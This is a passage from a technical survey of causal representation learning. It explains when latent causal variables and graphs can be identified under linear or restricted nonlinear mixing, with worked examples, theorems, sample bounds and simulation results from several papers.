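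## Linear mixing with weaker or fewer interventions

The method Squires and colleagues applied to the lung-cancer cells requires one perfect intervention on each latent variable. With linear mixing, we can work out how much identifiability is lost when the interventions are soft, have several targets, or are fewer than the latent variables.

### Soft interventions on a chain

Squires and colleagues prove that one soft intervention on each variable is still enough to recover the graph's transitive closure, which has an arrow from every ancestor to each of its descendants. Their theorem guarantees nothing more. The earlier chain from stress (z₁) to division (z₂) to protein production (z₃) shows what can go wrong. In this example, one experiment changes the variance of z₁, a second weakens the effect of stress on division from −0.8 to −0.3, and a third weakens the effect of division on protein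 production from 0.5 to 0.2. We then replace z₂ with the blend v₂ = z₂ + z₁.

| Equation | True model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Division, untreated | z₂ = −0.8z₁ + ε₂ | v₂ = 0.2z₁ + ε₂ |
| Division, weakened | z₂ = −0.3z₁ + ε₂ | v₂ = 0.7z₁ + ε₂ |
| Protein, untreated | z₃ = 0.5z₂ + ε₃ | z₃ = 0.5v₂ − 0.5z₁ + ε₃ |
| Protein, weakened | z₃ = 0.2z₂ + ε₃ | z₃ = 0.2v₂ − 0.2z₁ + ε₃ |

In the rival model, each experiment still changes exactly one equation, and an adjusted mixing matrix gives the same measurements. But this model has an extra arrow from stress to protein production, and its second variable, v₂, combines z₁ and z₂. A perfect intervention on z₂ would rule out the rival model, because v₂ would become z₁ + ε₂, which still depends on z₁.

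Choosing the graph with the fewest arrows can give the wrong graph. If stress did act directly on protein production, some choice of blends could remove that arrow and leave a chain. Varici and Acartürk (2023), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions*, show that this ambiguity disappears if the causal equations are sufficiently nonlinear, for example if each is a two-layer neural network. Their method picks the representation whose score changes least across environments, and under this condition it needs only soft interventions to recover the whole graph.

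Interventions that change only noise levels are at the other extreme. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) shows that if all interventions are of this kind, any causal graph fits the data, because the mixing matrix can absorb the unchanging causal coefficients.

### Surrounded variables

More variety in the soft interventions can recover the missing detail in the graph. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, let every mechanism change in every environment and assume no record of what changed. For linear causal equations and linear mixing, they require:

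- At least as many environments as latent variables, all with the same graph.
- Enough variety in each variable's coefficients. If a variable has two causes, its pair of coefficients gives one point in the plane per environment, and these points must not all lie on one line. With three causes they must not all lie in one plane, and so on.
- Independent noise terms, of which at most one is Gaussian and no two have the same distribution.

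The second condition rules out the rival in the table, whose coefficients for protein production are (0.5, −0.5) and (0.2, −0.2). Any further environment would add another point on the same line. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under these conditions, the data determine the graph exactly.

Their algorithm, LiNGCReL, starts by running linear ICA in each environment. This returns the rows of BₖH, the product of the causal mechanisms and the weights that compute the latent variables. Each noise term has its own distribution, so the analyst can match rows across environments. The rows for one variable span a space whose dimension is one more than its number of causes. With hᵢ again for row i of H, the chain gives

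W₁ = span(h₁), W₂ = span(h₁, h₂), W₃ = span(h₂, h₃).

W₂ and W₃ share only the direction h₂, so z₂ is identified up to scale. But h₃ appears only in W₃, alongside h₂, so it can't be isolated. For example, the variable v₃ = z₃ + z₂ fits every environment as well as z₃ does, with coefficients of 1.5 and 1.2 on z₂ instead of 0.5 and 0.2.

Ng and colleagues found the same ambiguity with nonlinear mixing, where a variable can stay mixed with its surrounding parents. In this example, z₂ is a surrounding parent of z₃. If stress also acted directly on protein production, W₃ would also contain h₁. W₂ and W₃ would then share both h₁ and h₂, making z₂ ambiguous too. A blend of z₁ and z₂ can't be detected in that graph because every equation that contains z₂ as a cause already contains z₁.

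Jin and Syrgkanis prove that more data of this kind cannot remove the ambiguity. For any model and any set of environments that meet their conditions, another model fits the data equally well but mixes every surrounded variable with all the causes that surround it. This holds even if every environment is a soft intervention on a single variable. A variable with causes but no effects is always surrounded, so the problem arises in every graph with at least one arrow.

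A perfect intervention on z₃ would resolve the ambiguity, because v₃ would still depend on z₂. The guarantee holds only for perfect interventions, but the error shrinks gradually as soft interventions approach perfect ones. If an intervention cuts the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.01 and the analyst treats it as perfect, the result is z₃ − 0.01z₂, which is close enough to z₃ for most purposes. The analyst still needs a reason from outside the data to believe that the intervention was that strong.

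Changing all the mechanisms at once also takes fewer experiments than changing one at a time. With soft single-node interventions, the number of interventions needed in the worst case grows with the square of the number of variables, because a variable with many causes needs many different versions of its mechanism.

In simulations with five, eight and ten variables, LiNGCReL found the exact graph in about 80% of models. The median error in the variables was below 1%, not counting the unavoidable mixing. The results depended heavily on the threshold for deciding the rank of a matrix, which the researchers tuned on models for which they knew the correct answers.

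### Several targets at once

Multi-node interventions are harder to use because their effects are added together. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk et al., 2024) shows how to separate these effects without knowing which nodes were targeted.

With linear causal equations, the precision matrix is a sum with one term per mechanism. Let Δᵢ be the change that an intervention on zᵢ alone would make to it. An intervention on z₁ and z₂ together then changes it by Δ₁ + Δ₂. If three experiments target {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, the analyst can compute

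½[(Δ₁ + Δ₂) + (Δ₁ + Δ₃) − (Δ₂ + Δ₃)] = Δ₁,

which is what a single-node intervention on z₁ would have shown. Differences between scores add in the same way, so the method also covers nonlinear causal equations.

The condition on the targets concerns a matrix with one row per latent variable and one column per experiment. An entry is 1 if the experiment targets the variable and 0 otherwise, and the rows must be linearly independent. The theorem therefore needs at least as many experiments as variables, in addition to the untreated data, and multi-node interventions do not reduce that number. Giving every variable its own pattern of experiments is not enough. With four variables and the targets {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 3} and {2, 4}, all four rows are different, but the theorem does not apply because rows 1 and 4 have the same sum as rows 2 and 3.

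The subtraction also assumes that every experiment targeting a given variable changes that variable's mechanism in the same way. If one drug halves the response to stress and another eliminates it, the two versions of Δ₁ differ and do not cancel.

Under these conditions, and if the interventions' effects are not too similar, Varici and colleagues obtain the same guarantees as for single-node interventions. With soft interventions, each learned variable may still be mixed with its ancestors. With perfect interventions and additive noise, the method recovers every variable up to order and scale. It also recovers the graph if every direct cause and its effect remain dependent whatever other variables are held fixed.

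The algorithm needs a lot of computation because the analyst does not know which experiments to add and subtract. It tries whole-number combinations of them until one leaves a single dimension, as happens with a variable that has no causes. For eight variables, there are 65⁸ combinations to search, or more than 300 trillion, although the algorithm can stop early.

Accuracy also drops as the number of variables grows. With perfect interventions, ten measurements and 100,000 samples per environment, the MCC fell from 0.98 for four variables to 0.87 for eight, and the average number of wrong arrows rose from 0.75 to 9.7. With eight variables, the recovered variables were much more reliable than the recovered graph. The true graphs had 14 arrows on average, so a method that returned no arrows would have made about 14 errors.

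The theorem is also useful outside causal representation learning. Xu, Hyvärinen and Magliacane (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding*, study measured variables that cause one another and also share hidden causes. The measurements are then a linear mixture of noise terms that may depend on one another, and recovering those terms is the problem that linear causal representation learning solves. Once a method such as that of Varici and colleagues has recovered them, the mixing matrix gives the causal arrows between the measured variables.

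### What non-Gaussian noise adds

Covariances leave out everything that distinguishes a skewed or heavy-tailed distribution from a Gaussian. Cumulants are a series of summaries of a distribution: the mean, the covariance, a three-way array that captures skewness, a four-way array, and so on. For a Gaussian, every cumulant from the third onwards is zero. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) uses these arrays, or tensors, to recover linear causal models.

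If x = Mε and the noise terms are independent, the third cumulant of x is

κ₃(x) = Σᵢ κ₃(εᵢ) · mᵢ ⊗ mᵢ ⊗ mᵢ,

where mᵢ is column i of M and the triple product is the array of all products of three of its entries. The covariance has the same form with two copies of mᵢ instead of three, and that difference matters. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent, each with variance 1 and third cumulant 1, and we rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The rotated variables w₁ and w₂ are still uncorrelated, but the joint third cumulant of w₁, w₂ and w₂ is 0.71, whereas for independent variables it would be zero. When the columns of M are linearly independent and the noise cumulants are not zero, only one set of columns fits the third cumulant, up to order and scale. Symmetric noise has no third cumulant, so the analyst must use the fourth or a higher one.

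In a causal model, M = G(I − A)⁻¹, where G is the mixing matrix and A holds the causal coefficients. Column i of M records everything that εᵢ does to the measurements, including through other latent variables. With g₁, g₂ and g₃ for the columns of G, the chain gives:

| Environment | Column for ε₁ | Column for ε₂ | Column for ε₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | g₁ − 0.8g₂ − 0.4g₃ | g₂ + 0.5g₃ | g₃ |
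| z₂ cut off | g₁ | g₂ + 0.5g₃ | g₃ |
| z₃ cut off | g₁ − 0.8g₂ | g₂ | g₃ |

The untreated row alone fits a model without arrows, as it did with covariances. The other rows give g₁ and g₂ separately, and the differences between rows give the coefficients. Matching columns across environments makes this a *coupled* tensor decomposition.

Leyes Carreno and colleagues prove that with non-Gaussian noise, one perfect intervention on each latent variable is enough and, in the worst case, necessary, which is the same requirement as with covariances. Unlike covariances, higher-order cumulants can also handle more latent variables than measurements. Three columns in a plane cannot be linearly independent, but a cumulant of high enough order still separates them if no two are parallel. Order 3(q − 1) is always enough for q latent variables, and lower orders often suffice.

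For ten latent variables, that formula gives a cumulant of order 27, and estimates of such a high-order cumulant are unreliable because a few extreme observations dominate them. Also, when there are fewer measurements than latent variables, many values of z give the same x, so a biologist could learn how the programs affect one another but not how active each one is in a given cell.

Soft interventions leave a set of possible graphs that all have the same ancestor relations, but sometimes the data rule out some graphs with those relations. For example, if four variables have all six possible arrows, the data generally rule out a chain, although a chain would fit in the corresponding three-variable case. For every graph that remains, infinitely many mixing matrices and coefficients fit, and Leyes Carreno and colleagues prove that no number of soft interventions reduces them to one. This agrees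 with the surrounded-variable result, since the last variable in a chain can always be mixed with some of its cause.

### A logarithmic number of environments

All the methods so far need at least as many experiments as variables. Lee and colleagues' method needs only a number of experiments proportional to log d for d variables, with several unknown targets in each. It uses what amount to do-interventions, which remove a target's noise as well as the influence of its causes.

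Variables held constant in an experiment contribute nothing to the covariance of the measurements, so the column space of that covariance is the span of the mixing columns gᵢ of the untargeted variables. The subtraction method failed on the design with targets {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 3} and {2, 4}. In that design, the experiment on {3, 4} gives the span of g₁ and g₂, and the experiment on {2, 4} gives the span of g₁ and g₃. The intersection of these spans is the direction of g₁, and the directions of the other columns can be found in the same way.

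This works if, for every pair of variables, one experiment targets the first but not the second and another does the reverse. A simple design numbers the variables in binary. For each digit, one experiment targets every variable with a 0 in that place, and another targets every variable with a 1. A thousand variables then need only 20 experiments. A somewhat larger number of experiments on random halves of the variables would almost certainly meet the condition too. The analyst does not need to know the targets in advance and can infer them from the dimensions of the intersections.

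*Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) had already recovered latent variables from multi-node data by assuming that the set of variables with nonzero variance is sparse. Lee and colleagues also recover the graph and the intervention targets, and they give error bounds for finite samples. To find the graph, they also need two untreated datasets in which the noise variances differ but the causal coefficients do not. The ratio of the two noise variances must be different for every latent variable. They then find the graph's arrows with an eigenvector calculation like the one that separated independent variables in two environments.

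Squires and colleagues prove that some models need one intervention per variable, but their proof covers only interventions with a single target, so it is consistent with these results. Allowing several targets is not enough to reach a logarithmic count, however. Varici and colleagues show that the pairwise condition is insufficient if the targets stay random, because the targets' columns then remain in the covariance.

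| Type of intervention | Experiments that suffice for 16 variables |
|---|---|
| Perfect, one target each | 16 |
| Perfect, several unknown targets | 16, if the target patterns are linearly independent |
| Do-interventions, several unknown targets | 8, if they separate every pair |

The untreated data come on top of these numbers.

Lee and colleagues suggest CRISPR screens that edit several genes at once as a natural source of such data. But disabling a gene may not hold a whole program at the same level in every cell. If the program still varies a little, the covariance keeps a small component in that program's direction, and the exact argument no longer applies.

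### How many samples these methods need

For n samples in total, p measurements and at most r untargeted variables in an experiment, Lee and colleagues bound the typical error in a column of the mixing matrix by a constant times

√(r log(pn)/n).

Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many samples, compared with 16 times under the bound of Acartürk and colleagues for single-node interventions. The comparison is not quite fair, because the newer method gets its faster rate from interventions that hold their targets fixed. Both results require noise-free measurements. The number of measurements appears only inside the logarithm, so adding thousands of genes has little effect on the bound.

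The graph is harder to recover than the mixing matrix. The method finds it with high probability only if the smallest nonzero causal coefficient is at least a constant times

√(d² log(pn)/n).

Halving an arrow's strength therefore roughly quadruples the amount of data required, and so does doubling the number of variables at the same strength.

These formulas assume that the signal is roughly equal in all directions. In the full bounds, the error in the mixing matrix is multiplied by the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the measurement covariances, and the smallest detectable coefficient is multiplied by the cube of that ratio. If one program affects the measurements so weakly that the ratio doubles, the smallest detectable coefficient rises eightfold, and it could take about 64 times as many samples to compensate. Nearly parallel mixing columns worsen the bounds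 further. Because the constants are unspecified, a laboratory can use the bounds to see how the data requirement grows, but not to calculate how many cells to sequence.

### Noisy measurements with a known graph

Measurement noise causes problems for every method that counts dimensions. The estimator in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, which needs a known graph and known targets, can handle this noise if the columns of the mixing matrix are perpendicular. That assumption is doubtful for gene programs that share genes, because two programs that only raise expression cannot have perpendicular columns if both raise the same gene. The paper describes a way to relax the assumption.

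Projecting the measurements onto those columns gives each latent variable, rescaled, plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². If y is the vector of projected measurements and D holds the scales, Tweedie's formula gives the best estimate of the noiseless values:

E[Dz | y] = y + σ² · ∇ log p(y).

The last factor is the score of y, which points towards values more common in the data. If a single variable has variance 4 and the noise has variance 1, y has variance 5, so the score is −y/5 and the estimate is 0.8y. This is *empirical Bayes*, because it uses the data to determine how far to pull each value back. The algorithm alternates between estimating the scores, denoising the latent variables, and updating the mixing matrix and noise level. To keep the scores manageable, it lets each component depend only on the variable, its direct causes and whether the experiment targeted it.

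In simulations of a four-variable chain, with 100 measurements and 2,000 samples per environment, the versions given the true graph or the full causal order were the most accurate. Estimates that ignored the differences between environments were worse but still beat principal component analysis. When the researchers wrongly labelled some variables as targets, accuracy fell gradually.

A test closer to real data used the activity of 11 proteins in human immune cells under nine conditions as the true latent variables, and simulated only the mixing and the noise. All the empirical Bayes versions estimated the latent variables with roughly half the median error of principal component analysis. Most of the improvement probably came from the denoising. The causal information seems to have contributed little, since a version that ignored the conditions was competitive and was among the best at recovering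 the mixing matrix. However, this was a hard test for the causal part of the method, because the experiments had targeted only six of the 11 proteins and the assumed graph left out feedback between proteins.

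## Restricting the form of a nonlinear mixing function

Few instruments mix their causes linearly. The pixel values in a camera image are not weighted sums of the objects' positions, and many sensors become less sensitive near the top of their range. Restrictions milder than linearity allow nonlinear mixing but still exclude most of the wrong variables that would fit the data if the mixing function were arbitrary.

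### Polynomial mixing

In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) assume that every measurement is a polynomial of degree at most p in the latent variables. They train an autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder together reproduce the input, and require the decoder to be a polynomial of degree p too. They prove that if the reconstructions are exact, the encoder recovers the latent variables up to an affine transformation.

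The proof compares degrees. Take one latent variable z, three measurements and p = 2. The true mixing function combines 1, z and z² with a coefficient matrix G, and the learned decoder combines 1, ẑ and ẑ² with a matrix H. Both produce the same measurements, so

G(1, z, z²)ᵀ = H(1, ẑ, ẑ²)ᵀ.

If G has full column rank, we can solve for the vector on the left, which makes both z and z² polynomials in ẑ of degree at most 2. But if z had degree 2 in ẑ, z² would have degree 4. So z has degree 1, and is a multiple of ẑ plus a constant. The same argument works for each of several variables, however they depend on each other. The learned variables only have to fill some region of space, because polynomials that agree on a region agree everywhere.

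Full column rank requires at least as many measurements as the polynomial has terms, which is 28 for six variables and degree 2, and 286 for ten variables and degree 3. Fewer measurements are enough if most coefficients are zero.

Do-interventions can then separate the variables. Suppose one dataset holds z₁ at a fixed value while z₂ varies, and the analyst looks for a learned coordinate that stays constant in it. By affine recovery,

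ẑ₁ = a·z₁ + b·z₂ + c.

When z₂ rises by 1, ẑ₁ changes by b, so ẑ₁ can stay constant only if b = 0. With more variables, the unfixed ones must together fill a region of their own space; otherwise, other combinations could stay constant too, as z₂ + z₃ would if z₃ always equalled −z₂. If the unfixed variables meet this requirement, one do-intervention on each variable recovers all of them up to order, scale and a shift. The analyst doesn't need to know which variable was fixed or at what value, and the causal graph may contain loops. Selecting existing photographs that share a background colour would work as well as an experiment.

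For weaker interventions, Ahuja and colleagues use the range of each variable instead of a constant value. An intervention on z₂ qualifies if z₂ can take the same values whatever its ancestors do, even if some values become more likely than others. All perfect interventions and some soft ones meet this condition. The analyst looks for a learned coordinate that fills a rectangle when plotted against each of several others. That coordinate then shares no true variables with those others, which the paper calls block affine recovery. If it fills a rectangle with every other coordinate, it is a single true variable up to scale and shift.

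Sometimes every combination of values occurs in the untreated data, so they already have this property. Blends of the variables would then leave some combinations missing, just as rotating the square into a diamond did, so an analyst can reject the blends without any intervention. The variables may be dependent, as long as no combination is missing. Moran and Aragam compare this to a designed experiment with observations in every cell of the table.

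This is plausible for two joints of a robot arm that can move freely. It fails when a cause limits the values of its effect, and the failure can go undetected. If z₂ = z₁ + e, with z₁ and e both between 0 and 1, then z₁ and z₂ fill a slanted parallelogram, but z₁ and e fill a square, so the method would return the noise e in place of z₂.

In simulations with 200 measurements and six or ten latent variables, one do-intervention per variable gave an MCC of at least 0.95 in every setting. Without interventions, looking for rectangles gave at least 0.91 when the variables were independent and uniform, but only 0.59 to 0.73 when some caused others. The hardest setting, with ten variables and a polynomial of degree 3, worked even though 200 measurements are fewer than the theorem requires.

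Recovery was worse on images of two balls, which are not polynomials in the balls' positions. One do-intervention per coordinate gave an MCC of 0.33 to 0.43. Using five different values per coordinate raised it to between 0.77 and 0.88, and further values added little. One value is not enough because a coordinate such as z₁ + (z₁ − 2)z₂ equals 2 whenever z₁ is held at 2, but depends on z₂ everywhere else. Each additional value of z₁ rules out more such combinations of z₁ and z₂. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for any smooth invertible mixing function, interventions at enough values approximately recover z₁ up to an invertible function.

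Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, explain why the polynomial guarantee is brittle. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function, including the mixing functions that go with wrong variables, so a correct model and a badly wrong one can fit almost equally well. Piecewise-linear functions have the same problem. In a toy example, the researchers used a piecewise-linear mixing function that is in theory identifiable up to a linear map. They started a VAE at the correct solution, and training moved it to a wrong but simpler one.

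Restricting the mixing function to a polynomial therefore helps most when the degree is low and known in advance, as for a sensor with a simple calibration curve. Raising the degree until the fit looks good gradually removes this benefit. Polynomials also describe photographs poorly, because a pixel's colour jumps when the edge of an object passes over it.

### Sparse mixing

An anchor is a measurement that depends on only one latent variable. Anchors come from linear factor analysis. In 2006, Silva and colleagues built on this kind of sparse structure in what Moran and Aragam describe as the first explicit treatment of models where both the latent variables and their causal graph are unknown.

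Suppose x₁ is an invertible function of z₁ alone in the true model and an invertible function of ẑ₁ alone in the learned one. Then ẑ₁ must be a function of z₁ alone. This rules out rotated axes, because z₁ would combine both rotated variables and x₁ would then depend on both.

The analyst does not need to know which measurements are anchors. If each latent variable has at least two anchors, and the latent variables are not too strongly correlated, two anchors for the same variable covary more with each other than either does with other measurements. *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (2021) extends this from linear models to neural networks. Its decoder gives each measurement a mask that switches off the latent variables that measurement does not depend on. Testing covariances directly would require a carefully chosen cut-off, so the method instead uses a prior that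 favours sparse masks.

Anchors are plausible in an exam where some questions test a single skill, or in a cell where some genes belong to a single program, but not in photographs, where a change in lighting affects every pixel.

To recover the latent variables without anchors, it can be enough that each one is the only latent variable shared by some group of measurements, as with the three overlapping instruments in the multi-view example. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) calls this condition structural sparsity and proves that it identifies independent latent variables if the learned mixing function is as sparse as possible. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends the proof to data with more measurements than latent variables, where the condition is also easier to meet.

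Moran and Aragam note that structural sparsity is equivalent to the *subset condition*: the measurements that depend on one latent variable must not all depend on some other one as well. Here is a case that violates it:

x₁ = z₁ + z₁³ + z₂, x₂ = z₂.

x₁ depends on z₁ and z₂, while x₂ depends only on z₂. If we replace z₁ with v = z₁ − z₂, x₁ still depends on two variables and x₂ on one, so sparsity cannot distinguish v from z₁.

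In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) study what can be recovered using sparsity when such conditions fail. They compare two groups of measurements and sort the latent variables by whether they affect the first group, the second or both. If the mixing function is nonlinear enough and the learned function has no more connections than the true one, the variables that affect both groups can be recovered as a block, which is z₂ in the example. Comparing more groups can divide the variables into smaller blocks, like the regions of a Venn diagram. The true mixing function does not have to be sparse, as long as different measurements depend on different sets of variables.

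The paper also states that variables affecting only one group are separated from the shared ones, even if the latent variables are dependent. The example contradicts this, because z₁ affects only x₁ but its replacement v contains z₂. Requiring the learned variables to be independent would rule out v, because v is correlated with z₂ even when z₁ is not. That requirement can't be used for causally related variables, so the subset condition is safer to rely on.

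In practice, Zheng and colleagues penalise the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each measurement with respect to each latent variable. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why such penalties can stop a VAE's axes from rotating freely. On images, the penalty raised the FactorVAE's disentanglement score from 0.48 to 0.58 on one dataset but only from 0.135 to 0.144 on another, and it slightly lowered a diffusion model's score on a third. With three random seeds per method, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

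### Additive decoders

Some images are roughly sums of parts, with each object contributing its own pixels. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, therefore assume

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂),

where z₁ and z₂ may each be a block of variables, such as the two coordinates of a ball. They prove block recovery without interventions, and the blocks may depend on one another.

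The proof uses the fact that changing one block has the same effect on the image whatever the other block is, so all mixed second derivatives between blocks are zero. This holds for the learned decoder too. Suppose each block is a single variable, and write the true variables as functions of the learned ones, z₁ = v₁(ẑ₁, ẑ₂) and z₂ = v₂(ẑ₁, ẑ₂). Differentiating the image with respect to ẑ₁ and then ẑ₂ gives

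f₁″·(∂₁v₁)(∂₂v₁) + f₁′·∂₁₂v₁ + f₂″·(∂₁v₂)(∂₂v₂) + f₂′·∂₁₂v₂ = 0.

Each of f₁′, f₁″, f₂′ and f₂″ is a vector with one entry per pixel. If these four vectors are linearly independent, their coefficients must all be zero. In particular, (∂₁v₁)(∂₂v₁) = 0, so at any point z₁ depends on only one learned coordinate. For that coordinate to be the same everywhere, the latent values in the training data must form one connected region, and each part's decoder must be injective.

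This theorem does not apply to linear mixing functions because their second derivatives are zero. It relies on nonlinearity, even though nonlinearity usually makes identification harder.

Occlusion breaks additivity, because a ball in front hides pixels of the ball behind it instead of adding to them. Two identical balls cause a different problem, since swapping them gives the same image. If the parts multiply, as with light passing through two filters, taking logarithms restores additivity by turning the product into a sum.

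Additivity also lets a decoder produce combinations absent from its training data. Lachapelle and colleagues trained decoders on images of two balls that were never both in the upper half of the picture. The additive decoder could still generate images with both balls in the upper half, because it had learned each ball's contribution separately. On these new combinations, the correlation between true and learned positions was 0.90, compared with 0.74 for an unrestricted decoder.

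When the balls moved in two dimensions and their positions were independent, the score for separating them was 0.92 with the additive decoder and 0.54 with a non-additive one. Both decoders had very small reconstruction errors, so reconstruction quality alone would not have shown which one had separated the balls. The researchers had removed all images with occlusion, which an additive decoder cannot represent.

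*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) reports a similar advantage on more realistic images for a decoder with a separate slot for each object. That decoder was a Transformer, while the unstructured decoder it was compared with was a convolutional network, so the slots may not explain the whole difference. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) treats additivity as a special case of a broader condition that allows limited interaction between blocks. This broader condition may suit real scenes better.

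### Geometric restrictions

A local isometry preserves small distances. Rolling up a sheet of paper, for example, does not change distances along the paper. A point's position on the sheet gives two latent variables, and its position in space gives three measurements. If two local isometries produce the same data, the map between their latent spaces also preserves small distances. Liouville showed in the nineteenth century that such a map between spaces of equal dimension must be affine.

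That recovers the latent variables up to an affine transformation even when they are dependent, so the methods for linear mixing can then be applied. But Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that if there are only as many measurements as latent variables, the restriction forces the mixing function itself to be affine.

Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that if the mixing function is close to a local isometry, the latent variables can be recovered up to a linear map and a small error. Unlike the polynomial guarantee, theirs weakens gradually as the mixing function moves further from a local isometry. If the latent variables are also independent and non-Gaussian, they can be approximately separated from one another. The proof does not cover sampling error.

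Weaker geometric conditions allow more mixing functions but guarantee less about recovering the latent variables. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) compares several such conditions for independent latent variables, at most one of which is Gaussian.

| Mixing function | What it preserves | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Local isometry | Small distances | Up to order, sign and shift |
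| Conformal map | Angles | The same, plus one common scale |
| Orthogonal coordinates | Right angles between the latent axes | Proved only in a local sense |
| Volume-preserving map | Volume | Not guaranteed, even locally |

The third row is the assumption behind independent mechanism analysis. Gresele and colleagues, who proposed the method, argue that if each latent variable affects the measurements in a way unrelated to the others, then those effects should be almost perpendicular in high dimensions. For example, two random directions in a space of 10,000 pixels typically have a cosine of about 0.01. The argument fails when the effects are related, as they are for gene programs that share genes.

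No restriction in the table makes independent Gaussians with equal variances identifiable, because rotating them preserves distances, angles and volume. Volume preservation also allows a rotation whose angle depends on the distance from the origin. Such a rotation twists the axes into spirals but leaves the distribution of two standard Gaussians unchanged.

Isometry is a strong assumption for real instruments. A sensor that saturates violates it, because the same change in the latent variable produces a smaller change in the measurement near the top of the sensor's range.

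### Discrete latent variables

Infinitely many invertible functions can transform a continuous latent variable, but a binary variable has only two, one that keeps 0 and 1 as they are and one that swaps them. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) uses this fact to recover binary latent variables from observations alone. The observed variables can be continuous, counts or binary, but they must be independent of one another given the latent state.

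Three binary variables have eight joint states. The proof divides the measurements into three groups and arranges their joint distribution in a three-way array. As with third cumulants, such an array generally has only one decomposition. The decomposition gives the distribution of the measurements in each state but not which state each distribution belongs to, so the states can be labelled in 8! = 40,320 ways.

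The pattern of connections between latent variables and measurements rules out most labellings. For example, one wrong labelling replaces z₁ with a variable that is 1 when exactly one of z₁ and z₂ is 1. A measurement that depended on z₁ alone would then depend on two variables. Under the subset condition, only 48 labellings remain, which differ in the order of the variables and in which value counts as 1. If each measurement is also higher when all its latent causes are present than when any is absent, only six labellings remain, which differ in the order of the variables.

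For K latent variables, the theorem requires two separate sets of K measurements. Within each set, every latent variable must be paired with a different measurement that depends on it, though that measurement may also depend on other latent variables. The remaining measurements must together depend on every latent variable, so at least 2K + 1 measurements are needed. Every joint state of the latent variables must also have nonzero probability, and the guarantee excludes a negligible set of parameter values. Because there are no interventions, the causal graph is recovered only up to its Markov equivalence class.

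In simulations with five latent variables in a chain and 1,000 samples, the method averaged 0.38 errors in the connections, counting both the causal graph and the links to the measurements, while an earlier method based on clustering averaged about 24. The method made many more errors with binary measurements than with continuous ones. With 13 latent variables and 7,000 samples, it averaged about 14 errors in a graph of 81 connections for binary data and about one for Gaussian data.

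Zhang and colleagues also analysed how long 620 American students spent on each of 29 mathematics questions. The method arranged three cognitive skills (knowing, applying and reasoning) in a directed path, which is plausible. But the test's designers had already specified which skills each question required, and the method used that information. The result is therefore a hypothesis about how known skills are related, but it is not evidence that the method can discover skills.

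Treating a variable as discrete is reasonable for whether a patient has a disease, but doubtful for a gene program whose activity varies by degree. If such a program is split into "on" and "off", its activity still varies within each state, so its genes remain correlated there even though the theorem requires them to be independent.

### Which restrictions the data can test

Data can rule out most of these restrictions, but a good fit shows only that some set of variables satisfies them, and these may not be the variables the user wants.

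| Restriction | Evidence against it | What a good fit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial of fixed degree | Fixing the same variable at a second value does not hold the same learned coordinate constant | Whether the polynomial only approximates the true mixing function |
| All combinations of values occur | No linear map makes the learned variables fill a box | Whether the sides of the box are causal variables or noise terms |
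| Anchors, with linear mixing | Two supposed anchors for one variable do not have proportional covariances with the other measurements | Whether the two share one variable or the same blend of several |
| Additive decoder | An unrestricted decoder reconstructs new images clearly better | Whether the parts that add up are the causal variables |
| Local isometry | The data lie on a surface that cannot be flattened without stretching, such as a sphere | Whether distances on the flattened surface match distances between latent values |
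| Binary latent variables | Measurements remain correlated within a state | Which value means "present", unless the direction of the effects is known |

Filling in the last column requires knowledge of the instrument. An engineer can say whether a sensor's calibration curve is a low-degree polynomial, and anyone who has seen the scene can say whether objects overlap. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) makes a similar point about post-nonlinear mixing, in which each sensor distorts a linear mixture. This form suits some audio and hyperspectral imaging problems, but most data used in representation learning may not have it. Exam designers can name anchors because they wrote the questions. For gene programs, a biologist would need separate evidence that each supposed anchor gene responds to only one program.

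## Interventions when the mixing function is unrestricted

Few users could justify assuming that a camera's mixing function is linear, polynomial or sparse. They can instead assume only that it is smooth and invertible, but they then need stronger assumptions about the latent variables or more interventions.

### Gaussian latent variables behind any mixing function

*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* keeps the linear causal equations of Squires and colleagues and assumes Gaussian noise, but allows any smooth invertible mixing function. The analyst needs a dataset without interventions and at least one single-node intervention on every latent variable, but does not need to know which variable each intervention targets.

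Take again the stress program z₂ = ε₂ that suppresses the division program z₁ = −z₂ + ε₁, with noise of variance 1. Experiment A cuts division off from stress and leaves it with variance 1. Experiment B lowers the variance of stress to 1/4. As in the proof for iVAE, the mixing function's stretching factor cancels in density ratios between datasets. The log density of a Gaussian is quadratic, so the log ratios of each experiment to the untreated data are quadratic too:

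A: −½z₁² + ½(z₁ + z₂)² = z₁z₂ + ½z₂²

B: −1.5z₂² + log 2

Each ratio contains only the target's old and new mechanisms. B's target has no causes, so its ratio needs only one square, while A's needs two, which is the same pattern as in the ranks of the precision matrices.

Now suppose a second model, with latent variables v₁ and v₂, fits all three datasets. Its log ratios must equal the true ones at every measurement.

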